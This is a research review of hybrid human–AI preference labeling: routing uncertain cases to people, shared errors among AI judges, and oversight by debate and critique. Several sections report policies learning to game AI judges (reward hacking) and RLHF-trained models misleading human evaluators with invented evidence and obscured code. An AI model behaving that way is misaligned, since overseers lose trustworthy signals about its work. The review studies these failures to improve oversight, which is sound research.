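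When the AI judge was right, this evidence raised the raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the judge was wrong, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, which could be chance. Adding the judge's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to about 86% when the judge was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Those raters were partly copying the judge, including the mistakes they were supposed to correct. Showing raters arguments for both verdicts didn't improve accuracy either.

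The researchers then collected enough ratings with evidence to take a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the routed sentences, and routing with these labels gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%.

Some of that improvement probably came from practice. The evidence-assisted round was open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds, while the unassisted ratings in the comparison came from the first round. Jain and colleagues say practice could help explain the high accuracy. In a final round, with more experienced raters in every group, routing was about equally accurate with unassisted people (90.3%) and with people shown evidence (90.5%). Showing people the judge's full output, including its confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the routed sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

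The gain from routing is the best-supported result, and it lasted as the raters improved. The extra two points from assistance apply at most to inexperienced raters. How much people's mistakes differ from an AI judge's also seems to depend on effort. In one comparison, a bonus for accuracy raised unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61% to 67%, though their overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

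Judged by its labels alone, the study comes close to passing the three-way test. The hybrid beat both the AI judge and the crowdworkers, even in the final round, when the crowdworkers' majority vote was right on 85.8% of all the sentences. But trained fact-checkers could check every sentence, since they supplied the correct answers. The method therefore extended oversight beyond what the crowdworkers could provide, but it was a cheaper approximation of the fact-checkers' work.

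The researchers also didn't train a reward model on the labels. How much a 1.6-point improvement in label accuracy would help a reward model depends on whether the corrected errors were systematic or random.

### The errors that confidence doesn't reveal

About 125 of the AI judge's 236 errors were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, so the routing rule would not have sent them to a person. These errors made up three-quarters of those left in the best hybrid. Even if people had labeled all 280 routed sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

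A higher threshold wouldn't have solved this. Across all the sentences where the AI judge was confident, it was right about 92% of the time and the human majority about 82%, so sending them all to people would have added more errors than it removed.

Some errors can go undetected because the researchers measured confidence by running one model many times, which shows how consistently it reaches a verdict. If the model misreads a source in the same way on every run, its confidence is 1.0 even though it is wrong. RLTHF looks for labels that conflict with a reward model's predictions. This may catch some confident errors, but only if the judge labeled similar pairs correctly.

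A developer could instead check a random sample of the confident cases. In this study, 200 such sentences would have contained about 15 AI errors. If the crowdworkers had caught 9 of them, about the same proportion as on the routed sentences, they would also have rejected about 30 correct verdicts, given their overall accuracy on confident cases. Three in four of their disagreements with the judge would then have been their own mistakes. Such an audit is useful only if the reviewers are more reliable than the judge, or if there is a cheap way to settle the disagreements.

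A second AI judge catches fewer of the first one's errors than it would if the two made mistakes independently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with two "decision models", Jev and Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no reasoning. The comparison used 5,003 verdicts from seven benchmarks with human judgments. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

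A decision model that kept its confident verdicts and passed the rest to a fast, inexpensive language model gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with a threshold set using the correct answers. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, so routing among AI judges in this study was mainly a way to save money.

The "errors" in these figures are disagreements with human ratings, and some may not be mistakes. On most panels with graded scales, Jev and the language models gave lower marks than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that unstated rating conventions could produce that pattern.

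### Errors that AI models share

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a measure of shared mistakes has to allow for that. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses a score called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{observed}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{chance}}$ is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time would by chance both be right on 81% of cases and both be wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. On questions with more than two options, CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement and also uses the probabilities the models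 assign to each option.

The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, because mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, it was 42% compared with 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company and between more accurate models, the latter even after the researchers adjusted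 for company and other shared characteristics. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because exam writers deliberately include tempting wrong options, and two models could choose the same one for different reasons.

Preference pairs are closer to what hybrid labeling uses. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation $\rho$ between judges' errors and used it to calculate how many independent judges a panel of $n$ is worth:

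$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The study's main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93% on RewardBench (a collection of preference pairs for testing judges), but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone.

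This measure describes how much statistical evidence the votes add to one another, but it doesn't predict accuracy. A panel of six frontier models and five small ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its vote was slightly less accurate on RewardBench than the vote of the three frontier models.

Panels can also be unanimous and wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were right on 29% of the items and all nine were wrong on 5.1%. There were 51 unanimous errors in the whole set, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. A developer who kept only the unanimous items would have had roughly one wrong label for every six right ones.

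Errors in the answer keys could also explain why more accurate judges share more errors. Suppose 5% of reference labels are wrong and several judges are each truly right 97% of the time, with independent errors. Each judge would appear to be right about 92% of the time, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.59, because most of them would be correct answers that the key marks as wrong. For judges that are right about two-thirds of the time, the same faulty labels would add only about 0.02 to the correlation.

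Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation among their open models. By this arithmetic, that is expected for judges with many real errors, and it is little evidence about very accurate ones. They also adjusted for how difficult the small models found each pair, and the correlation among frontier models on RewardBench hardly changed. Difficulty is therefore a poor explanation, but faulty labels remain a possible one. The researchers say that their experiment doesn't identify the cause.

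Someone would have to recheck the pairs where the best models all disagree with the answer key. If the key is wrong on many of these pairs, correcting the models to match it would make the models worse.

### Errors that AI judges share with people

Evidence that AI models make similar mistakes to one another doesn't show whether people make those mistakes too. If invented citations fool every available AI judge, a panel of them will be confident and wrong, and a system that sends cases to people only when the judges disagree will leave these cases with the AI. But a person who looks up the citations will see the problem. The human labels can then be used to correct the error, and they are more valuable because the models are similar.

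If the AI judges share a medical misconception with the human labelers, neither a human-labeled set nor a random audit would reveal the error. Measurements of similarity between models don't directly measure how common such errors are.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, show mathematically why more reviewers don't help when they share a bias. Suppose reviewers approve correct labels 80% of the time and wrong labels 20% of the time. But on some pairs, a shared preference for long answers leads them to approve the wrong label 80% of the time too. A company starts out 60% sure that a label is correct, and eight of ten reviewers approve it. If the company treats the reviews as independent and ignores the bias, it will become more than 99.9% sure.

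Suppose instead that the company allows for a 30% chance that the bias is present. If approvals keep arriving at the same rate, its confidence settles at

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.7}{0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3} \approx 0.78$$

More reviews of the same kind can't raise it further, because a correct label and a wrong label that the bias favors produce the same pattern of approvals. A different kind of check, such as asking someone to label the pair from scratch, helps if the bias affects it differently. Yang and colleagues report that planning checks this way reduced the combined cost of checks and errors by an average of 4.65% compared with a method that tracked correctness and bias separately. In their simulations, the planning method was given the strength of each bias in advance. A developer would have to estimate this, which again requires cases with trustworthy labels.

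Direct evidence on whether people and AI judges make the same mistakes is limited. The DeepMind study found some overlap in fact-checking, but combining the two still helped. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) had people and AI judges score answers to riddles from different cultures. Human annotators disagreed about correctness on 27% of the answers that divided two AI judges, 8.4 times the rate on answers where the judges agreed. Disagreement between AI judges is thus a good sign that a case is difficult, but people also find those cases difficult. Sending them those cases would still help if they were more accurate on them than the judges, as they were in the DeepMind study.

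A difference in mistakes can also help a model that learns from the labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports experiments that trained larger "student" models on labels from smaller "teacher" models, using 12 teacher–student pairs and 15 language tasks. The students gained more on tasks where their mistakes had been less like their teachers'. After training on the teacher's labels, the student was also right on 42% of the questions that the teacher got right but the larger model got wrong even after training on correct labels. Some of those successes may have been chance differences between training runs, but the result suggests that a model can pick up knowledge from a weaker source as well as make better use of its own. None of the teachers were people, so the experiments don't show whether people's mistakes differ enough from a model's to have the same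 effect.

### Where AI judges go wrong

People could correct some of the known weaknesses of AI judges. These judges tend to favor answers from models like themselves. In one example from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, a large Qwen model rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% compared with 41%). According to Kim and colleagues, this can happen because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. A person who knows the subject has no reason to make the same mistake.

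AI judges are also more likely to reject valid answers when they are unexpected. In *CulturalRiddles*, individual judges rejected 25–29% of answers that annotators considered valid but different from the expected one, compared with about 5% of those that annotators simply labeled correct. Because people recognized the unexpected answers as valid, a human-labeled set could reveal this bias if it included enough of them, rather than only standard answers.

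Sometimes the judge lacks information it needs. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant searched for sources and replied that they didn't give enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the researchers also showed the judge the sources, it pointed to a passage that gave a price per square foot.

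The researchers, who work at the company Hosho, found the same effect on a larger collection of answers. Without the sources, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 57–59%, a measure that weights catching faulty answers and passing sound ones equally and on which chance is 50%. With the sources, they reached 78–80%. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but paying more didn't make up for the missing material. Most of the quantitative predictions the researchers derived from a theory of control systems failed, so the measurements deserve more weight than the theory. Human labelers who see only the reply would probably miss the same error as the judge. In that case, both miss it because the developer didn't show them the sources, and the developer can fix this by showing the sources to both.

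*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem when GPT-3.5 labeled pairs of responses. Its labels matched human ones on 78% of open-ended questions but only 56% of math problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions. On the math and multiple-choice questions, it tended to favor detailed, well-presented responses over correct ones. When the researchers first checked final answers against an answer key, agreement rose to about 80% on both. Current models are far better at mathematics, so the lower figures are out of date.

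Li and colleagues also trained a policy on the original AI labels and had people evaluate its responses. After training, evaluators preferred the policy's responses to other responses more often than before. But when they judged whether each response was satisfactory, the share they rated satisfactory fell by 4.6 percentage points, or about 11 of the 240 test prompts, which could partly be noise. The researchers attribute the higher preference to better style and the lower satisfaction to less correct and truthful responses. People comparing two responses, as they do when they supply preference labels, may therefore have been swayed by the same qualities as the AI judge, even though they noticed some of the errors when judging one response at a time.

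## What happens when a model is trained against a judge with blind spots

The error rates in the previous sections mostly come from responses that nobody had optimized to score well with the judge. Training shifts a policy toward whatever the judge scores highly, including wrong responses that the judge accepts, so a mistake that was rare when the developer tested the judge can be common by the end of training.

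### How a small error grows

The training objective that Lee and colleagues used gives an idea of how large the effect can be. In theory, the policy that maximizes it gives each response a probability of

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{(1-\beta)\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. With their $\beta$ of 0.05, the exponent is 19 times the score.

Suppose an AI judge gives correct responses a score of 1 and most wrong ones a score of 0. It has one blind spot, a kind of wrong response that it scores the same as a correct one or slightly higher. These responses make up 2% of the starting policy's output, so a test before training would find the judge is right 98% of the time. The table shows how common they would become if training reached the theoretical optimum.

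| Correct responses before training | Blind-spot responses before training | After training, if they score 1.0 | After training, if they score 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 4% | 64% |
| 5% | 2% | 29% | 95% |

Training removes nearly all the responses that the judge recognizes as wrong, which leaves the correct ones and the ones in the blind spot. A policy that was right half the time had 25 correct responses for each blind-spot response, while one that was right 5% of the time had only 2.5. The damage is even greater if the judge slightly prefers the flawed responses, because the exponent turns an advantage of 0.2 into a factor of about 45. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, but it moves in the same direction. The judge's accuracy before training was 98% in every case, so the developer could not have used it to predict the outcome.

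### Zhou's self-play experiment

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this kind of growth on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each training question and then judged them itself, without an answer key. Zhou used two rounds of direct preference optimization to make the model favor answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by requiring an answer format that left little room for reasoning. Zhou graded the answers separately, against a key not used in training.

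On the 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the policy's accuracy stayed at about 20%. These are averages over three runs with very similar results.

One model was both policy and judge, so training might have made it a more lenient judge. Zhou checked this on 128 of the problems by having the original, untrained model judge the answers from before and after training. Its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 65% for the earlier answers to 89% for the later ones, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. A preference for length doesn't explain the result, because the accepted wrong answers were shorter on average after training. They were neatly laid out but had mistakes in the arithmetic.

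A judge that accepts 65% of wrong answers is already too poor for any careful developer to use. The 8-billion-parameter version is a better example of an error that grows, because it accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 93% afterward.

Zhou also ran a control that rewarded answers for matching the answer key and kept everything else the same. The difference between the judge's pass rate and the policy's accuracy changed by less than one point, and accuracy rose by three points. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not the training method. But training against a flawed judge doesn't always have this effect. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the false acceptance rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

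### Why the gap depends on the policy's accuracy

Zhou's main measure is the judge–truth gap, the judge's pass rate minus the policy's accuracy. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. The pass rate is

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives the gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \le 1-a$$

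The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, so that $f$ and $t$ are both 1. A policy that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of up to 80 points, while one that is right 90% of the time can have a gap of no more than 10. This is just arithmetic, since no pass rate can exceed 100%, and it holds for any judge. How close training comes to the limit is an empirical question:

| Task and policy | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap (points) | Gap after training (points) | Wrong answers accepted after training |
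|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, 4B, little reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6% |
| Math, 8B, little reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0% |
| Math, 4B, written-out reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0% |
| Factual questions, 4B | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 | not reported |

The gap was small in the two high-accuracy settings because the policy gave few wrong answers. With written-out reasoning, the judge still accepted more than half of those wrong answers after training. On the factual questions, which came from the TruthfulQA benchmark, the gap was negative because the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

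A high average accuracy can also hide a large gap on part of the data. Suppose a policy is right on 95% of routine cases and 20% of difficult ones, and one case in ten is difficult. Its overall accuracy is 87.5%, so the gap can't exceed 12.5 points overall, but it could reach 80 points on the difficult cases.

These cases are difficult for the policy, but they aren't always hard cases in the sense used here, which means cases that people struggle with. A policy might be right about nearly all the proofs that no labeler can follow, which would leave few errors for training to amplify. But a developer who can't check the proofs doesn't know how accurate the policy is on them, or how large the gap could be.

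### Stronger judges and written-out solutions

Zhou's largest gaps came from policies that had little room to reason. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, removed that restriction and kept the judges separate from the policies. Two small policies wrote full solutions to the same kind of math problem, and Wang trained them by reinforcement learning against a range of fixed judges, for 12 combinations.

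A judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 27% of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training and 86% late in training. A judge with 7 billion parameters went from accepting 22% of the larger policy's wrong answers to accepting 54%. Average accuracy on held-out problems rose by no more than 4 points in any combination of judge and policy. It fell sharply under the weakest judges, in one case from 33% to 2%.

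In a control that rewarded correct answers, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The smaller policy didn't detectably improve even with correct rewards, so its failure to improve under the judges isn't evidence against them, but its sharp declines under the weakest judges are evidence against those judges.

The better a judge could tell right answers from wrong ones beforehand, the smaller the share of additional wrong answers it ended up accepting. However, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that a judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether policies would exploit it, and that policies did so only on prompts they usually failed.

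Wang's 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one wrong answer in which every step was right except the last, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Almost anyone could check that sum, so a human label would have exposed the judge's error. But the labeled answer has to come from that stage of training. If people label only the starting policy's answers, the human set may contain few examples of the errors that matter later. Debiasing has the same problem when the human-labeled set comes from an older model, whose responses differ from the current model's.

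Using the human set to improve the judge before training has a similar weakness. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers tuned a judge on a subset of 15 directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time, but it matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. A developer with only the subset would have greatly overestimated the judge's agreement with human labels, even before a policy began to exploit the judge.

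*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a much larger model as the standard on tasks without an answer key. Policies trained with small judges eventually earned very high scores from those judges, while the larger model's ratings of the same policies fell. The decline was less severe when the small judges reasoned before giving a verdict.

### Making the judge answer first

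Zhou tested several remedies on the answers that had fooled the judge. The most obvious was to tell the judge to solve the problem itself and reject an answer when in doubt, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on the 128-problem set.

Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The judge could still see the policy's answer throughout. The false acceptance rate fell to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer accepted. With a Llama judge, the rate fell almost as much, to 3.5%.

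This works because the judge can accept a wrong answer only by giving the same wrong answer itself. If it solves a share $s$ of the problems independently, its false acceptance rate satisfies

$$f \le 1-s$$

The judge solved 93% of the problems, so $f$ could be at most 7%. $f$ was lower still because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, and the judge and the policy rarely made the same mistake. Zhou takes the 71.9% rate as a sign that the judge let the answer it was shown influence its own, instead of really solving the problems as instructed. The two conditions also differed in how the judge accepted an answer (an exact match replaced a score), so the improvement might not come entirely from the order of the steps.

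In a further experiment, Zhou used a stricter version as the training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and in three runs it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This stopped the judge's pass rate from inflating, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

Having a judge commit to its own answer before grading works only if the judge can solve the problem and the answer is short enough to compare. Zhou tested the first requirement on programming problems, without any training. For each problem, the judge chose one of 16 programs, which is a simple way of optimizing against it. Zhou then measured the gap between how often the judge accepted the chosen program and how often that program passed its tests. Committing to a solution first cut the gap from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it from 59 to 64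 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

The math experiment was unusually favorable because the judge was much more accurate than the policy. The same model solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% as a policy, because the policy's format suppressed its reasoning. A developer who trains a leading model against a judge of similar ability lacks this advantage. The judge may also share the policy's misconceptions, as AI models often do even before training. It would then write down the same wrong answer as the policy and accept it. Zhou acknowledges that the method assumes largely independent errors and leaves open-ended responses to future work. Debate between models is another possible remedy, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports success using it as a training signal.

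### What the experiment means for hybrid labeling

Zhou's judges were ordinary language models given instructions. Nobody trained them on human labels for the task or used a human-labeled set to correct them, so the experiment tests the mechanism that worries skeptics but not hybrid labeling itself. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

Both sides can cite these results. Skeptics can point out that other AI judges didn't solve the problem. After training, a Llama judge accepted 57% of the policy's wrong answers, up from 48%, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. In the run with the mildest effect, Zhou found that 55% of the wrong answers still passed when the original judge and these two all had to agree. Using their agreement as the training reward raised the share of the policy's wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. A larger judge not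 used in training also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers.

Supporters of hybrid labeling can point out that the hidden answer key exposed the failure immediately. Checking 100 of the trained policy's answers would have been enough to reveal it, since the judge would have accepted about 94 and only about 20 would have been correct. Any adult could have supplied those labels in a few minutes per problem. A small human-labeled set can therefore detect this kind of failure on checkable cases, as long as people keep labeling new responses during training. On hard cases, it works only if the responses that fool the judge don't also fool the people.

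### Errors that scores cannot reveal

Developers sometimes hope to manage without such labels by comparing several AI judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no method of this kind can detect an error that all the judges share. They write judge $j$'s score for response $y$ as

$$r_j(y) = q(y) + b_j + e_j(y)$$

where $q(y)$ is the true quality, $b_j$ is how lenient the judge is on that prompt and $e_j(y)$ is its remaining error. Now take any function $h(y)$ that averages zero over the possible responses, add it to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

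$$\bigl[q(y)+h(y)\bigr] + b_j + \bigl[e_j(y)-h(y)\bigr] = r_j(y)$$

In this invented example, three judges score two responses, and two explanations fit their scores equally well. The scores are the same, but the quality of the responses differs.

| | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the three judges | 7, 8, 9 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Explanation A: true quality | 8 | 6 |
| Explanation A: shared error | 0 | 0 |
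| Explanation B: true quality | 5 | 9 |
| Explanation B: shared error | +3 | −3 |

In both explanations, the first judge scores a point too low and the third a point too high. The first response is better under A, and the second is better under B. Both explanations produce identical scores, so we can't tell which is correct by examining the judges' disagreements, adding more judges with the same error, or weighting the scores in any way.

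The proof shows that a developer has to add either evidence from outside the panel or an assumption about how the judges err. The human set can supply outside evidence. But the proof applies to human judges as well as machines, so if people share the error, their scores will also fit both explanations.

Outside evidence also contains mistakes, and as with faulty answer keys, these can look like errors that the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that comparing the judges with two standards whose errors are unrelated would solve this, because only the judges' real shared error would appear in both comparisons. Such standards are hard to find. When they used two reward models from different families as standards, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

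### How many judges a panel is worth

When judges share some of their errors, a panel is equivalent to fewer independent judges than it has members, and developers can calculate how many. By the formula Hossain and colleagues used, five judges whose errors are equally large and have an average correlation $\rho$ of 0.5 count as $5/(1+4\times 0.5)$, or about 1.7, independent judges. Adding judges with the same correlation can never raise that number above $1/\rho$, which is 2 here. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests with real models, a panel of four counted as about 1.5 independent judges.

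They also work out what this means when a developer generates $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. The winner tends to be a response that the judges overrated. If the judges' errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the average overestimate, apart from any constant leniency, is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log K}{J_{\text{eff}}}}$$

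where $J_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent judges that the panel is worth. With 16 candidates and $\sigma$ equal to 1, this limit is 2.4 for a single judge, 1.8 for the panel of five and 1.7 for an unlimited panel with the same correlation. If the developer increases the number of candidates from 16 to 256, the limit for the panel of five rises to 2.6, above where the single judge started. More optimization can thus use up everything a developer gained by adding judges.

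Averaging judges' scores is still worthwhile. In a test with 32 candidate answers per math problem, five judges together selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the same judges individually, and overrated the selected answers less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly selected better answers than a plain average. The policy was very weak, though, with only 3% of its answers correct.

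A developer also needs known right answers to measure $\rho$, because the errors to correlate can't be identified without them. A value measured before training may be too low afterward if the policy has moved toward responses that all the judges overrate.

### Training on human approval

People can be fooled in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with rewards that imitated human approval, then had people judge the results. In one task, the models answered a question about a long story and argued for their answer. The researchers used two reward models for this task, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The other task was programming. The researchers rewarded any program that passed its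 two easiest tests, because evaluators tended to test programs with a few simple inputs.

They then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes per program. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All verdicts wrong, before → after |
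|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, people approved more answers, but the answers were correct hardly more often. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. They tried at least as hard as before, since they used their full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs. The trained policies supported wrong answers with more believable invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people much less often.

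They also tried an automatic detector that reads a model's internal state. It was nearly perfect at finding flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on the policy that had unintentionally been trained to mislead people. That supports Leike's caution about planted flaws, because a check that catches deliberate flaws may miss those that arise as a side effect of training.

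A later reexamination casts doubt on how typical these results are. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the setup may explain much of the effect. Their longer account, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reports that the training code cut each story off after a few hundred words. The policy usually couldn't have known the answer, and the reward models didn't receive the story at all, so the policy could earn more reward only by sounding convincing.

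Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer policy that had room to reason, and they gave both models the full story. Accuracy then rose with the reward. With the new policy but without the full stories, accuracy was much lower, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't rerun the task-specific version, retrain the programming policy, or repeat the study with human evaluators. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they object to treating these experiments as evidence of how strong that incentive is in normal practice.

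Wen and colleagues reply that they withheld the story from the reward model deliberately, because real evaluators often have no time to check a long document. If so, the original experiment resembles training on hard cases, where the source of the reward can't check the facts, and the repaired version resembles training on cases where it can. Human-only labeling would have the same weakness on hard cases, so the gap Zhou measured isn't a reason to prefer it to hybrid labeling there. In the one setting Chandna and colleagues retrained, giving both models the information they needed to check an answer made a large difference to whether training improved the policy.

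## Whether people can be helped to check harder cases

The argument that hybrid labeling only saves money depends on the set of cases people can check staying fixed. If better tools make some hard cases checkable, people can label those too, and the human-labeled set then contains evidence about them. The AI judge described earlier is right on 95% of checkable cases. If half of all cases are checkable, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%. If better tools raised the checkable share to 80%, and the judge did equally well on the added cases, the range would narrow to between 76% and 96%.

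That requires people with assistance to be reliably right, and not merely more confident.

### Critiques that a person can confirm

One way an AI assistant can help is by looking for flaws and leaving the labeler to confirm them. For example, it might point to a line of code that it thinks has a bug. The labeler then checks whether the bug is real and decides how much it matters.

Critiques are better at showing that a response is bad than that it is good. A confirmed flaw is solid evidence against a response, but a critic that reports no flaws may simply have missed them. Preference labels are harder still, because the labeler has to compare two responses. If the critic finds a small flaw in the better one and misses a large flaw in the worse one, a labeler who checks the critique carefully will still pick the wrong response.

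*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites work from 2022 and 2024 in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critiques sometimes described problems that didn't exist. The 2022 work also found that larger models write better critiques but produce responses that are harder to critique, so it isn't clear that the better critiques make up for the added difficulty.

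People can also contribute by ruling things out. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the cause isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such judgments, called complementary labels, to estimate an AI system's accuracy on tasks that no single expert could do. In the simplest case, a question has $K$ options and the expert is equally likely to rule out any of the wrong ones. If the system's answer is the option ruled out on a share $m$ of questions, its accuracy is

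$$A = 1-(K-1)\,m$$

With four options and $m$ at 10%, the system is right 70% of the time. Each point of sampling error in $m$ becomes three points in $A$, so the method needs many labels. It also doesn't help with an ordinary preference pair, because ruling out one of two responses is the same as choosing the other.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, a second model attacks the answer, and a judge who may be weaker than both models decides. Proponents hope that false claims are harder than true ones to defend against a capable opponent, so the judge only has to follow the exchange.

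Elasky and colleagues tested whether this produces better labels. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its answer. A copy of it, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The comparison condition, called consultancy, had no critic. The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with known answers.

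The table gives the gain from debate in macro-F1, a score that weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers equally. The last column, based on a review of transcripts, shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself when its verdict was correct.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
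| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers hardly more often. For a training signal, accepting fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because training amplifies the wrong answers that a judge accepts.

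Debate failed in the two pairings where the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In those pairings the judges also stopped checking and tended to summarize the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a critic with something to add and a judge that tries to verify what the critic says. Both conditions failed in the same two of only five pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The size of the effect also depended on the prompt's wording, and a simpler prompt cut the gain in the first row from 14.0 points to 7.3.

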